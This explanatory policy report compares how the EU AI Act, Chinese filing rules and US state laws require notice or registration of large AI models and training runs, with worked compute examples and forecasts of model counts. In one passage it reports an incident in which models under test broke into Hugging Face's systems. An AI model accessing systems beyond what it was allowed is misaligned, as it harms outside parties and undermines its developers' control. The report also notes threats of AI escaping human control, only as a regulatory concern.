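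The Commission expects a notice before training begins, when no model is on the market, apparently because the duty depends on what the provider intends. For runs that were under way or planned when the duties began, it expected notification within two weeks from companies that were training a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. A company that means to keep its model rather than sell it may not have to notify at all. A company could also delay notification by leaving the decision open, and an official would find it hard to prove what it had intended.

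The Commission narrows this gap by treating some internal use as placing on the market. A model that a company uses only internally counts if that use is "essential" to something the company offers its customers, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. For example, a bank that trained a very large model and used it to decide on loans to people in France would have to notify the Commission even if nobody else had access to the model.

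How the Act applies is less clear if an AI company uses an unreleased model to write software or design its next model. The company could argue that the model was not essential because its engineers would have managed without it. It could also point out that the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market, and that it has supplied the model to nobody. The Commission could reply that the Act's preamble excludes only internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. The Court of Justice might have to decide which argument is right.

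The rules for counting compute make the question more important. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, using about 10^26 FLOP, and keeps it private. It then uses the parent to generate 5 trillion tokens of training text, which takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Training a smaller model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the parent's training does not count, the total for the smaller model is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and the company could sell it without notifying the Commission. Whether the company had to notify the Commission of the parent would depend on whether generating the training text made the parent essential to a product, which seems arguable but far from certain.

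The legal commentator Zhang Ying makes a similar criticism in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), published on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. In Zhang's view, the Act was written with finished products in mind, so it is open to interpretation whether the safety duties apply to a model that its developer is still testing and does not plan to release. Zhang discusses an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident suggests that a model can cause harm outside a company before anyone has placed it on the market.

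The Commission considers a model's life to start with its main training run. If a company later sells the model, the safety duties therefore cover the period when the company was training and testing it. This reading does not extend the duties to a model the company never sells. California's law covers such models better, at least for large developers, which must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

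### What has happened since August 2025

The duties applied for a year before the European Commission could investigate or punish anyone. Providers that were already training or planning a model above the threshold had until 16 August 2025 to send a notice. The Commission described notification as a straightforward duty that providers should meet without further delay, but it allowed more time for complex safety measures.

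Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats later versions as the same model, so this extra time can also apply to a product launched in 2026 if the company built it from an older training run. A model's absence from the Commission's records would therefore not prove that its provider had broken the law.

The European Commission has not published the number of notifications or the names of the companies that sent them. In a statement about the start of enforcement, it said that the AI Office had received information from providers since 2025 and held technical discussions with them about their safety practices. This suggests that at least some companies had notified the Commission.

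Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission appears not to have published the list by early December 2026, sixteen months after the duties began. It would be the Act's closest equivalent to a public register of frontier models. New York's list will cover only developers, and the Act's existing database covers certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, rather than the models behind them. Protecting trade secrets might justify leaving out a model that its developer has not announced, but it is a weak reason to leave out well-known products.

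Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion that failed to notify could therefore be fined up to €300 million, far more than New York will fine a company for a missing disclosure statement.

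The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. All the recipients were providers of general-purpose models. Those with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions, so the AI Office must have had some idea which models these were, whether from notifications or from its own research. Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies received requests, but the Commission did not publish a full list of recipients.

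The office had 145 people in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Notification helps such a small office because it makes developers responsible for identifying the largest models.

Notifications are confidential, so the public does not know whether any Chinese developer has notified the Commission. The Act applies to Chinese developers that offer models in the EU, including by uploading them to a public website for download there. The nearest available evidence is on published summaries of training data, which AIAL could find from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and others had recently released models. A company that does not publish a summary may well have neglected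 its other duties too, but it could have notified the Commission without publishing one. Some Chinese models may also fall below 10^25 FLOP and would not have needed notification.

A developer outside the EU can also shift the notification duty to another company. If it first supplies a model to a company outside the EU and clearly rules out use in the EU, it does not become the model's provider under EU rules. A company that nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider instead, and would have to determine whether the model's training exceeded 10^25 FLOP, perhaps without access to the developer's records.

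The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, left the notification procedure unchanged. The Commission's online edition of the law, based on the text of 27 July 2026, labels the passages the Omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 51 and 52. As proposed, the package mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, reduced paperwork for smaller companies and gave the AI Office more control over systems built on general-purpose models.

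The threshold may still change. An internal Commission document listed a review of it among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same document gave low priority to work on the criteria for designating models, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. If the Commission keeps to these priorities, it will continue to rely mainly on compute to identify the models that providers must notify it about.

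## China's algorithm filing system and its later threshold proposal

China's first requirement to file algorithms with the government took effect on 1 March 2022, twenty months before the Oxford statement. Further rules extended it to synthetic media in January 2023 and to chatbots that August, so most of the system was in place before the scientists first called for registration. The requirement applies to services offered to the public and does not depend on training compute. In September 2024, a government standards committee suggested registering AI systems above a computing threshold, but the suggestion has no legal force and no binding rule appears to have followed.

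### Recommendation algorithms

The 2022 rules cover algorithms that choose, rank or generate what people see online, such as the one that picks the next clip in a short-video app. They also cover algorithms that assign orders to delivery riders. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads the filing system and issued the rules with the public security ministry, the industry ministry and the market regulator, according to the Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies.

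Under Article 24, a provider must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力). Within ten working days of launch, it must use an online system to enter its name, the form of the service, the field of application and the type of algorithm. It must also submit a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. The Guangzhou guide adds a signed undertaking and an account of how the company organises responsibility for algorithm safety.

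The regulator publishes a short description of roughly how each algorithm works, where the company uses it and why, but the self-assessments stay confidential. The first list, in August 2022, had 30 entries. Companies must display their filing number in the app or on the website, so users can check that the company has filed.

The regulator has 30 working days to issue the number if the documents are complete. It can decline an incomplete filing, but it must give reasons. A company that launches a video app on Monday 1 June and files on the last permitted day, 15 June, might not receive its number until late July, when the app has been running for eight weeks.

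The authorities can warn a company that does not file and order it to do so. If it refuses, they can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000) and stop it from updating its content. A developer missing from New York's list would owe about as much as the largest fine after two weeks. The ban on updates is much more serious, since a news app that cannot add stories soon becomes useless.

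### Synthetic media and chatbots

The rules on "deep synthesis", in force since 10 January 2023, apply to technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The criteria for who must file, the documents required and the deadline are the same as for recommendation algorithms. The regulator publishes deep synthesis algorithms in a separate list, which began with 41 entries in June 2023. If the regulator finds a serious risk, it can order a service to stop accepting new users or to suspend some of its functions.

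These rules also apply to companies that supply the technology to others. If a developer provides a voice-cloning model to a video app, both companies may have to file. The regulator may therefore receive a filing from the model's developer, but only after someone has built a service on the model.

The measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require services that could sway public opinion to undergo a safety assessment as well as the existing algorithm filing. Officials developed this requirement into a fuller procedure called large-model filing (大模型备案), which the Guangzhou guide treats as separate from algorithm filing. The company applies to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, which forwards the application to the national office. The national office adds models that pass to a public list.

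For the assessment, companies follow a technical standard released in February 2024. It lists more than 30 safety risks, according to CSET, which translated it. Some, such as bias and leaks of personal data, are also familiar outside China. Others are specific to Chinese censorship, including how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history.

The standard also requires the developer to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out forbidden content. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of acceptable questions, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything about politics. These tests need a trained model,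 so a developer can only complete a large-model filing after the main training run.

The regulator can ask providers to explain the source, size and type of their training data, how they labelled it, and how their algorithms work. The measures do not mention training compute. The standard's most relevant clause on compute, which CSET singles out, requires an assessment of supply-chain security for the hardware behind a model. The assessment presumably covers whether a supplier could cut off a developer's chips. A developer could complete it without disclosing how many chips it had used or for how long.

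A newer national standard on the same subject, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has applied since 1 November 2025. Its translators at CSET are unsure whether the authorities can enforce its stricter requirements, because Chinese developers compete so intensely and release new models so quickly.

A company that offers the public a service based on someone else's model may be able to use a lighter procedure. If the model has already gone through filing and the company connects to it directly, for instance through the developer's programming interface, the company only has to register the service. The Chinese term, 登记 (*dengji*), is an ordinary word for registration, but here it applies to a product built on the model.

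| Procedure | In force | Who must act | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm filing | March 2022 | Providers of recommendation services that can sway opinion | Short description and filing number |
| Deep synthesis filing | January 2023 | Providers of such services, and companies that supply their technology | Short description and filing number |
| Large-model filing | Grew from the rules of August 2023 | Providers of generative AI services that can sway opinion | Entry in the national list |
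| Registration (*dengji*) | Also grew from the rules of August 2023 | Providers of such services that connect to a filed model | Entries in lists that local offices publish |

The Oxford signatories wanted people who sell or use a powerful model to register, as well as those who create it. China's lighter procedure comes closer to this than anything in the American or European rules, since a travel company that puts a chatbot on its website may have to register even if it did not train the model. But a hospital that used the same model only to summarise patients' notes would not have to register, because it would not be offering a service to the public.

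### Why an unreleased model falls outside the system

The test of public opinion and social mobilisation comes from 2018 rules on safety assessments for online services, which named forums, chat groups, live streams and similar channels. The test is about how many people a service could reach and what it might lead them to think or do, so a model's size is irrelevant. A chatbot that discusses local news could meet the test even if it runs on a small open model that took less than 10^23 FLOP to train.

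The 2023 measures also explicitly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a model with 10^26 FLOP and have its own engineers use it to write software, or sell it only to customers abroad, without filing anything under the measures.

The rules' purpose helps explain this gap. China wrote its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs as secondary concerns, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). A model that the public can't use can't spread forbidden content to them, however capable it is, but it could still escape its developer's control or help its owner carry out a cyberattack, two of the dangers that worried the scientists.

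Officials seem to interpret the duty to file broadly. According to the Guangzhou guide, anyone using recommendation algorithms to provide online information to users in China must file, although a comment in the guide quotes the narrower wording of Article 24. The law firm DLA Piper makes a broader claim in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), which describes the current approach as requiring the authorities to assess and approve "all AI systems". That can't be literally true, since the measures exempt private research and internal use, but it may be reasonable advice for a foreign company thinking of launching a chatbot in China.

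### Whether filing amounts to approval

Under the 2022 rules, a company can file an algorithm when its service is already running, so algorithm filing is not approval. Large-model filing is much closer to approval. The Guangzhou guide describes it as filing for a service to go online, and the regulator publishes a model's number only after the model has passed. DLA Piper infers that AI systems hosted abroad are, strictly speaking, illegal in China because they have not gone through this process, and that the authorities could block them.

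Baidu had to wait for clearance before opening its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone, which a system that only recorded launches would not have required. It introduced the chatbot in March 2023 but limited access while the rules were still in preparation. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, sixteen days after the measures took effect, when the authorities cleared a first group of companies.

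The government had a legal reason to avoid calling the filing requirement a licence. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, ministries cannot create a new licence through their own rules; that takes a law or a decision from a higher authority, such as the State Council, China's cabinet. The generative AI measures are ministry rules, so formally they could create a filing duty but not a licensing system. This may not be why the government chose the word "filing", but because of it, the word is poor evidence that companies are free to launch.

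Even if large-model filing is effectively a licence, it applies only to offering a service. Developers do not need permission to start or continue a training run. The Oxford signatories, by contrast, wanted developers of the most advanced systems to satisfy regulators during training as well as before deployment.

The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 generative AI services that had completed filing by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, or about 20 a month. Another 105 had completed the lighter registration. By the end of March 2025, the number of filed services had reached 346, and the list has grown since. Companies continued to comply with the filing process throughout 2024, according to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter. The authorities do not publish how many applications they reject or how long applicants wait, so the counts do not show how hard it is to pass.

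The list's length also makes it a poor guide to frontier models. In 2024 the US Commerce Department estimated that at most 15 companies were above the American thresholds, so most of the 346 Chinese services are probably based on models far smaller than those the American and European rules were meant to find. Each entry gives the model, its company, where the company is based and when it filed, but not the training compute, so outsiders cannot use the list to sort the models by size.

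### The threshold clause of September 2024

The closest Chinese match to the Beijing statement's demand is a sentence in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. TC260, a national committee under the Cyberspace Administration that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, released the framework on 9 September 2024, six months after the Beijing dialogue. The framework describes AI risks, from unreliable answers to systems that copy themselves and try to seize control from humans, and suggests ways to reduce them.

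Section 5.1 suggests that China should "register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". It also suggests registering systems that companies use in certain industries, whatever their size. Registered systems would need safety protections throughout their life cycle, including design, research and development.

The Chinese term for "register" here is 登记备案, which joins the words for registration and filing, so a Chinese reader would probably think first of an extension of the existing filing system.

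The clause resembles the Beijing statement but is vaguer on almost every point. It covers systems and does not mention training runs. The Beijing statement called for registration above "compute or capability thresholds", so either measure might be enough, but the English text of the framework joins computing and reasoning with "and". A strict reading would exclude a model that used enormous compute but reasoned poorly. Neither text gives a figure or a deadline.

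The framework also leaves unclear what "computing capacity" (算力) measures. The term normally refers to hardware speed, in operations per second. Here it could mean the total computation used to train a model, as in the AI Act, or the speed of the machines that run it, which would be closer to the American threshold for computing clusters. "Reasoning" (推理) is also ambiguous, because Chinese engineers use the same word for inference, the process by which a trained model answers a question. A clause about the computing power needed to run a system would cover popular services with many users, while one about training compute would cover frontier models.

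The timing of registration is just as unclear. The framework's life-cycle requirement covers research and development, which might mean that a developer should register before or during training. But the clause appears under a heading about managing AI applications, which suggests that it was written for finished products. In that case, a developer could comply by recording its safety measures during training and showing the records to the authorities at launch.

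DLA Piper reads the clause as a proposal to reduce regulation, so that only large systems and those in certain industries would still need assessment and approval before launch. That would be almost the opposite of what the scientists wanted, which was to add oversight where there was none. The framework does not propose ending the existing filing duties or make registration a condition of launch, so DLA Piper's reading goes well beyond the text. It is still plausible, because a tiered system usually means lighter rules for the lower tiers.

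### The clause's legal force and version 2.0

The clause is not binding. DataGuidance's *Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* describes the framework as neither a compulsory law or regulation nor a national standard, and the clause itself is worded as a recommendation ("We should register"). The framework still has some official weight. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reported on the day of the release that a director at the Cyberspace Administration had called the framework a landmark achievement.

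Other parts of the same framework became rules quite quickly. Section 5.2 called for standards and regulations on labelling AI output. Sheehan and Singer report that in January 2025, four months after the release, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and that some of the labelling standards were in effect by that October. More than two years after the release, the registration clause has not led to a comparable rule. Labelling serves the government's long-standing interest in controlling content, which may explain why the labelling rules came faster.

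TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration's announcement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a technical document of the standards committee, so it is not binding either. It gives more detail on dangers the scientists had emphasised, including help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. It suggests "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations.

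Version 2.0 also sorts AI risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the three factors that determine the level: where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Intelligence loosely measures capability, but none of the factors is training compute. The two factors about use are hard to apply to a model still in training, which has no users and may not yet have a definite purpose.

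None of these accounts of version 2.0 mentions the registration clause, so it is unclear whether the new version includes it. SESEC reports that version 2.0 keeps the overall structure of version 1.0 and adds detail, which makes it more likely that the clause is still there. But the new grading system also addresses which AI deserves closer attention, and TC260 may have replaced the threshold with it. The practical difference is small for now, because the clause would be no more binding in version 2.0 than in version 1.0.

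### The scholars' draft laws

Chinese legal scholars have also drafted complete AI laws. In March 2024, the same month as the Beijing dialogue, a group of them released one such draft, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Zhang Linghan teaches at China University of Political Science and Law, and Yang Jianjun at Northwest University of Political Science and Law. Despite its official-sounding title, the draft is a scholars' proposal (学者建议稿, as its Chinese subtitle puts it). It has no legal force, and the government has not adopted it as a bill.

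The draft imposes its strictest duties on "critical AI" (关键人工智能), a category that includes some large foundation models and AI used in critical infrastructure. As with the EU's category of models with systemic risk, a model's size can be enough to trigger extra duties before anyone has shown it to be dangerous. The draft gives no figure in FLOP and, like the 2024 framework, would leave the government to decide how large a model must be to qualify.

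Chinese scholars were already considering separate treatment for the development of some AI before the Oxford meeting. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, which a research group published in August 2023, proposed a "negative list" of AI products and services that companies could develop or provide only with a permit. Those off the list would need only filing. Requiring a permit to develop a product is licensing, and is stricter than anything in the government's own rules. The list would depend on a product's importance and potential harm, with no compute threshold.

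Experts disagree about how much such drafts matter. Geopolitechs writes that Chinese academics debate AI governance intensely, but many of their discussions seem to have little influence on policy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach China's leaders. Both can be right, since scholars may influence how officials think about a problem without persuading them to adopt a particular text. The sceptics have been right so far about a comprehensive AI law, since the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 mentioned such a bill but the government has not published one.

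### Measures on frontier models in 2025 and 2026

China's newer measures on frontier models have mostly been voluntary or very general. In July 2025 CnAISDA, a network of leading Chinese research institutions, published its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which builds on commitments that a Chinese industry alliance issued in December 2024. CnAISDA is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries, and its prominent experts include Andrew Yao.

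Signatory companies promise to appoint someone responsible for safety, test models for dangerous behaviour before releasing or updating them, and tell the public what their models can and cannot do. They do not promise to register models, disclose training compute or tell the government about a run in advance. Public disclosure might make a register less necessary for released models, but a company has nothing to disclose publicly about a model it does not release. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and had not led to strict safety evaluations of frontier models at home.

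An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives future rules a firmer legal basis but does not itself require developers to register anything.

On 15 July 2026 TC260 published a draft national standard for classifying and grading the security of AI applications. It had invited organisations to help write such a standard ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, so the draft is probably the main result of the new grading system. China Briefing gives the comment deadline as 13 September 2027 and calls the consultation unusually long. The year is probably a misprint, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication, a normal consultation period for a Chinese standard. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity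 Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on National Standard* confirms the opening date.

The draft standard covers applications, as its title indicates. A bank might use it to decide how closely to supervise an AI system that approves loans, but a developer has no application to grade yet during a training run. The standard could become relevant to frontier models if regulators later required filings for applications with the highest grades.

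Two days after TC260 published the draft, President Xi Jinping referred to the risk of losing control of AI in his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the participants wanted leading companies to develop AI "with prudence" and deploy frontier models safely. They also wanted governments to explore tiered management, a phrase that heads the threshold clause in the 2024 framework. The statement does not mention registration or a threshold.

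Several specialists commented on the speech in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that China still focuses on the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on the models behind them. Lu thought Chinese officials saw model safety as a distant problem while their country's models lagged behind, and are taking it more seriously now that the gap has narrowed. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

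If Schaefer is right, the next Chinese rules will apply to finished models, as large-model filing already does. As of early December 2026, no Chinese law, national standard or published draft appears to require developers to register models or training runs because of their training compute.

Export controls might eventually change that. In the same DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted media reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open-source models, perhaps because of safety concerns or to stop valuable technology from leaking abroad. Such a restriction would have to take effect before a developer put its model's parameters online, so officials would need to know which companies were close to finishing a powerful model, which they cannot learn from the filing system.

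## The same training run under each rule

A company that trains one very large model could have to notify the EU, file a statement in New York, publish a report in California and make a filing in China, each with different information and at a different time. The New York and California laws would require nothing for a model a tenth as large. If the company kept that smaller model for its own use, it might not have to tell any of these authorities about it.

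### Three models

The small model in this comparison is V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported that it has 37 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The medium model is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The large model is hypothetical and would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or 87 days on 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of top speed.

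Counting only active parameters greatly lowers the compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters in all. The formula in the European Commission's guidelines uses the total number, but the Commission offers it only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. A developer who mistakenly applied it to V3 would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times too much, and would notify the Commission even though the model is well below the threshold.

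Suppose one company trains all three models from scratch in 2027. It has more than $500 million in revenue, works in both California and New York, and sells its models in the EU. Whenever it releases a model, it also opens a chatbot to the public in mainland China. Few real companies are in this position, but using a single example allows a direct comparison. The rows for the revoked US order show what would apply if the order and the quarterly notices that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 were in force.

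If the company releases the model, it must report the following:

| Rule | Small (3.3 × 10^24) | Medium (3.8 × 10^25) | Large (3 × 10^26) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order (revoked) | Nothing | Nothing | Quarterly notices to the Commerce Department, starting up to six months before the run |
| California, SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Public report at release; incidents to the Office of Emergency Services |
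| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing | Disclosure statement to the Department of Financial Services before development; public report at release; incidents to the same department |
| EU AI Act | No notice; documentation if the AI Office asks | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 | Same as medium |
| Chinese filing | Safety assessment and filing with the Cyberspace Administration before launch | Same as small | Same as small |
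| Beijing statement | Registration with its government only if the compute threshold is below 3.3 × 10^24 | Registration if the threshold is 10^25, but not if it is 10^26 | Registration at either figure |

If the company keeps the model for its own use, it must report much less:

| Rule | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order (revoked) | Nothing | Nothing | Same notices as for a release |
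| California, SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months; incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing | Same disclosure statement; risk summaries, normally every three months; incidents |
| EU AI Act | Probably nothing | Probably nothing, unless the model is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU | Same as medium |
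| Chinese filing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Beijing statement | Same as for a release | Same as for a release | Same as for a release |

China's rules treat the three models alike, because filing does not depend on compute. The medium model falls between the European and American thresholds, so only the EU would require notice of its training. The Beijing statement gives no figure, so a government could follow it without requiring registration of the medium model. A government that chose a capability threshold could also require registration of the small model, if the model did well enough on the government's test.

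Keeping the large model private would make no difference under the revoked order, the Beijing statement or New York's disclosure requirement. Huxiu reports that Illinois's law goes a little further than California's by naming development as a trigger, although its main disclosures, like California's, are due at deployment.

### When each authority would find out

Suppose the company finishes its compute estimate for the large model on 22 February 2027, starts training on 1 March, finishes in late May and releases the model on 1 September. The company must give New York the disclosure statement by 1 March, but the statement would not mention the run. It must notify the European Commission by 8 March, when the run has already used about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the revoked order, the company would have notified the Commerce Department on 15 January if it had already planned the run, and otherwise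 on 15 April, about halfway through the run.

California would receive nothing specific to this model until the company assessed the risks of using it internally, and might receive nothing until the release report in September. The Chinese authorities would receive their filing before the chatbot opened, but only after the company had a finished model to test. The scientists in Beijing did not specify when a developer should register.

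The same 100,000 chips could train the medium model in 11 days, so a company that completed its estimate on the first day of the run could finish training before the Commission's two-week deadline for notice. The Act also requires notice "without delay", which might make waiting that long unlawful, but the Commission would have to show that the company could have sent the notice sooner.

Little of this would reach the public. Companies send documents to the AI Office through a confidential online system called EU SEND, and the Commerce Department would have kept companies' answers secret. New York would publish the company's name, and China would publish the model's name. The company would not have to include the large model's training compute in its release reports in California and New York.

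The penalties also differ widely. Hiding the medium model from the Commission could cost a large company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission could not impose the fine quickly, because EU procedural rules require it to let the provider respond to its preliminary findings first. In New York, a disclosure statement 100 days late would cost $100,000. In China, the company would probably worry more about losing a launch than about any fine.

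### How many models pass the thresholds

A compute threshold is only practical if the number of models above it stays manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of each year. The table gives the median forecasts and, in brackets, the range containing 90 per cent of the results.

| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
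| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecasters started with the total computation the world would use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023, when each group of models received about ten times as much computation in total as the group one-tenth its size.

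The number of models this produces depends heavily on the size of the largest run. A run that takes half of a year's training compute leaves little for others of similar size, whereas there could be 20 runs if each takes 5 per cent. Kumar and Manning varied the largest run's share between roughly those limits and repeated the calculation 1,000 times.

In a test on 2020 to 2023, the method's ranges contained every actual count, but this is weaker support than it seems because the method was built using data from those years. Its median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and the actual count was 24, but the size of that year's largest model had been set from the data.

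*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reaches a similar result using a different method. Epoch AI projected spending on the largest run, chip prices and the number of notable models released each year. It expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a cautious scenario, 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts are not independent, since Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database.

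No complete count for 2026 appears to be public. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025, and Epoch AI could not rule out 22 more. That puts the mid-2025 count between 33 and 55, in line with the forecast of 32 to 64 for the end of that year. Only two of the listed models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. This is a journalist's expectation rather than a count, but it is consistent with the forecast, which implies about 30 more models during 2026.

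Outsiders can no longer count these models with much confidence, because many developers do not publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It worked out many of the others from test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU threshold, but the model had used 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Developers could determine the correct figure from their own logs, which is a good practical argument for requiring a notice.

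All these figures leave out models that companies never release. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and a company with 1 million could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so each of those runs would be above the European threshold. A register of all large runs could therefore be much longer than a register of released models.

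Even supervising the products could strain the EU's staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With 77 models above the threshold, each person would have about two to follow. The EU will supervise a somewhat different number, since some models are not sold there and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

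### Ways to get more from less compute

A more serious problem is that training compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do, partly because algorithms have improved. When Epoch AI checked its method on DeepSeek-V2, an earlier and smaller relative of V3, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP from the model's test scores, but DeepSeek had used only 1.0 × 10^24. If other developers learn to train as efficiently, models with the abilities of today's medium one will take less than 10^25 FLOP to train, even if no one is trying to avoid the law.

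Developers can also reduce the compute they need by reusing an existing model. In distillation, for example, a new model learns from the outputs of an older "parent". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that such methods reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. A developer might then match the medium model with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below every threshold in the table. The paper recommends that regulators allow for this reduction when they calculate a model's compute. The European Commission leaves out the parent's training. This does less harm if the parent is also on the market, because its provider should already have sent a notice.

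Reinforcement learning raises the question of which computation to count. The model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Heim and Koessler would leave out this kind of training, which follows the main run. They knew of no typical case in which it used more than about 14 per cent of the main run's compute, but they also cited estimates that improvements after the main run can add as much ability as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times.

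Developers have since moved away from ever larger main runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Epoch AI believes OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's main run than for its predecessor's. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier versions, it would have needed 10^27 FLOP. A forecast that assumes main runs will keep growing as before may therefore predict too many models above the thresholds, while models below the thresholds keep improving.

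California and the EU count later training, so reinforcement learning can push a model over their thresholds. The small model would need about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP of later training, twice its main run, to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The revoked US order was unclear about whether later training counted. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that American officials count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original compute. Under that rule, a model with a main run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and 14 per cent more in later training would stay below the federal threshold, although its total of 1.03 × 10^26 would put it above California's.

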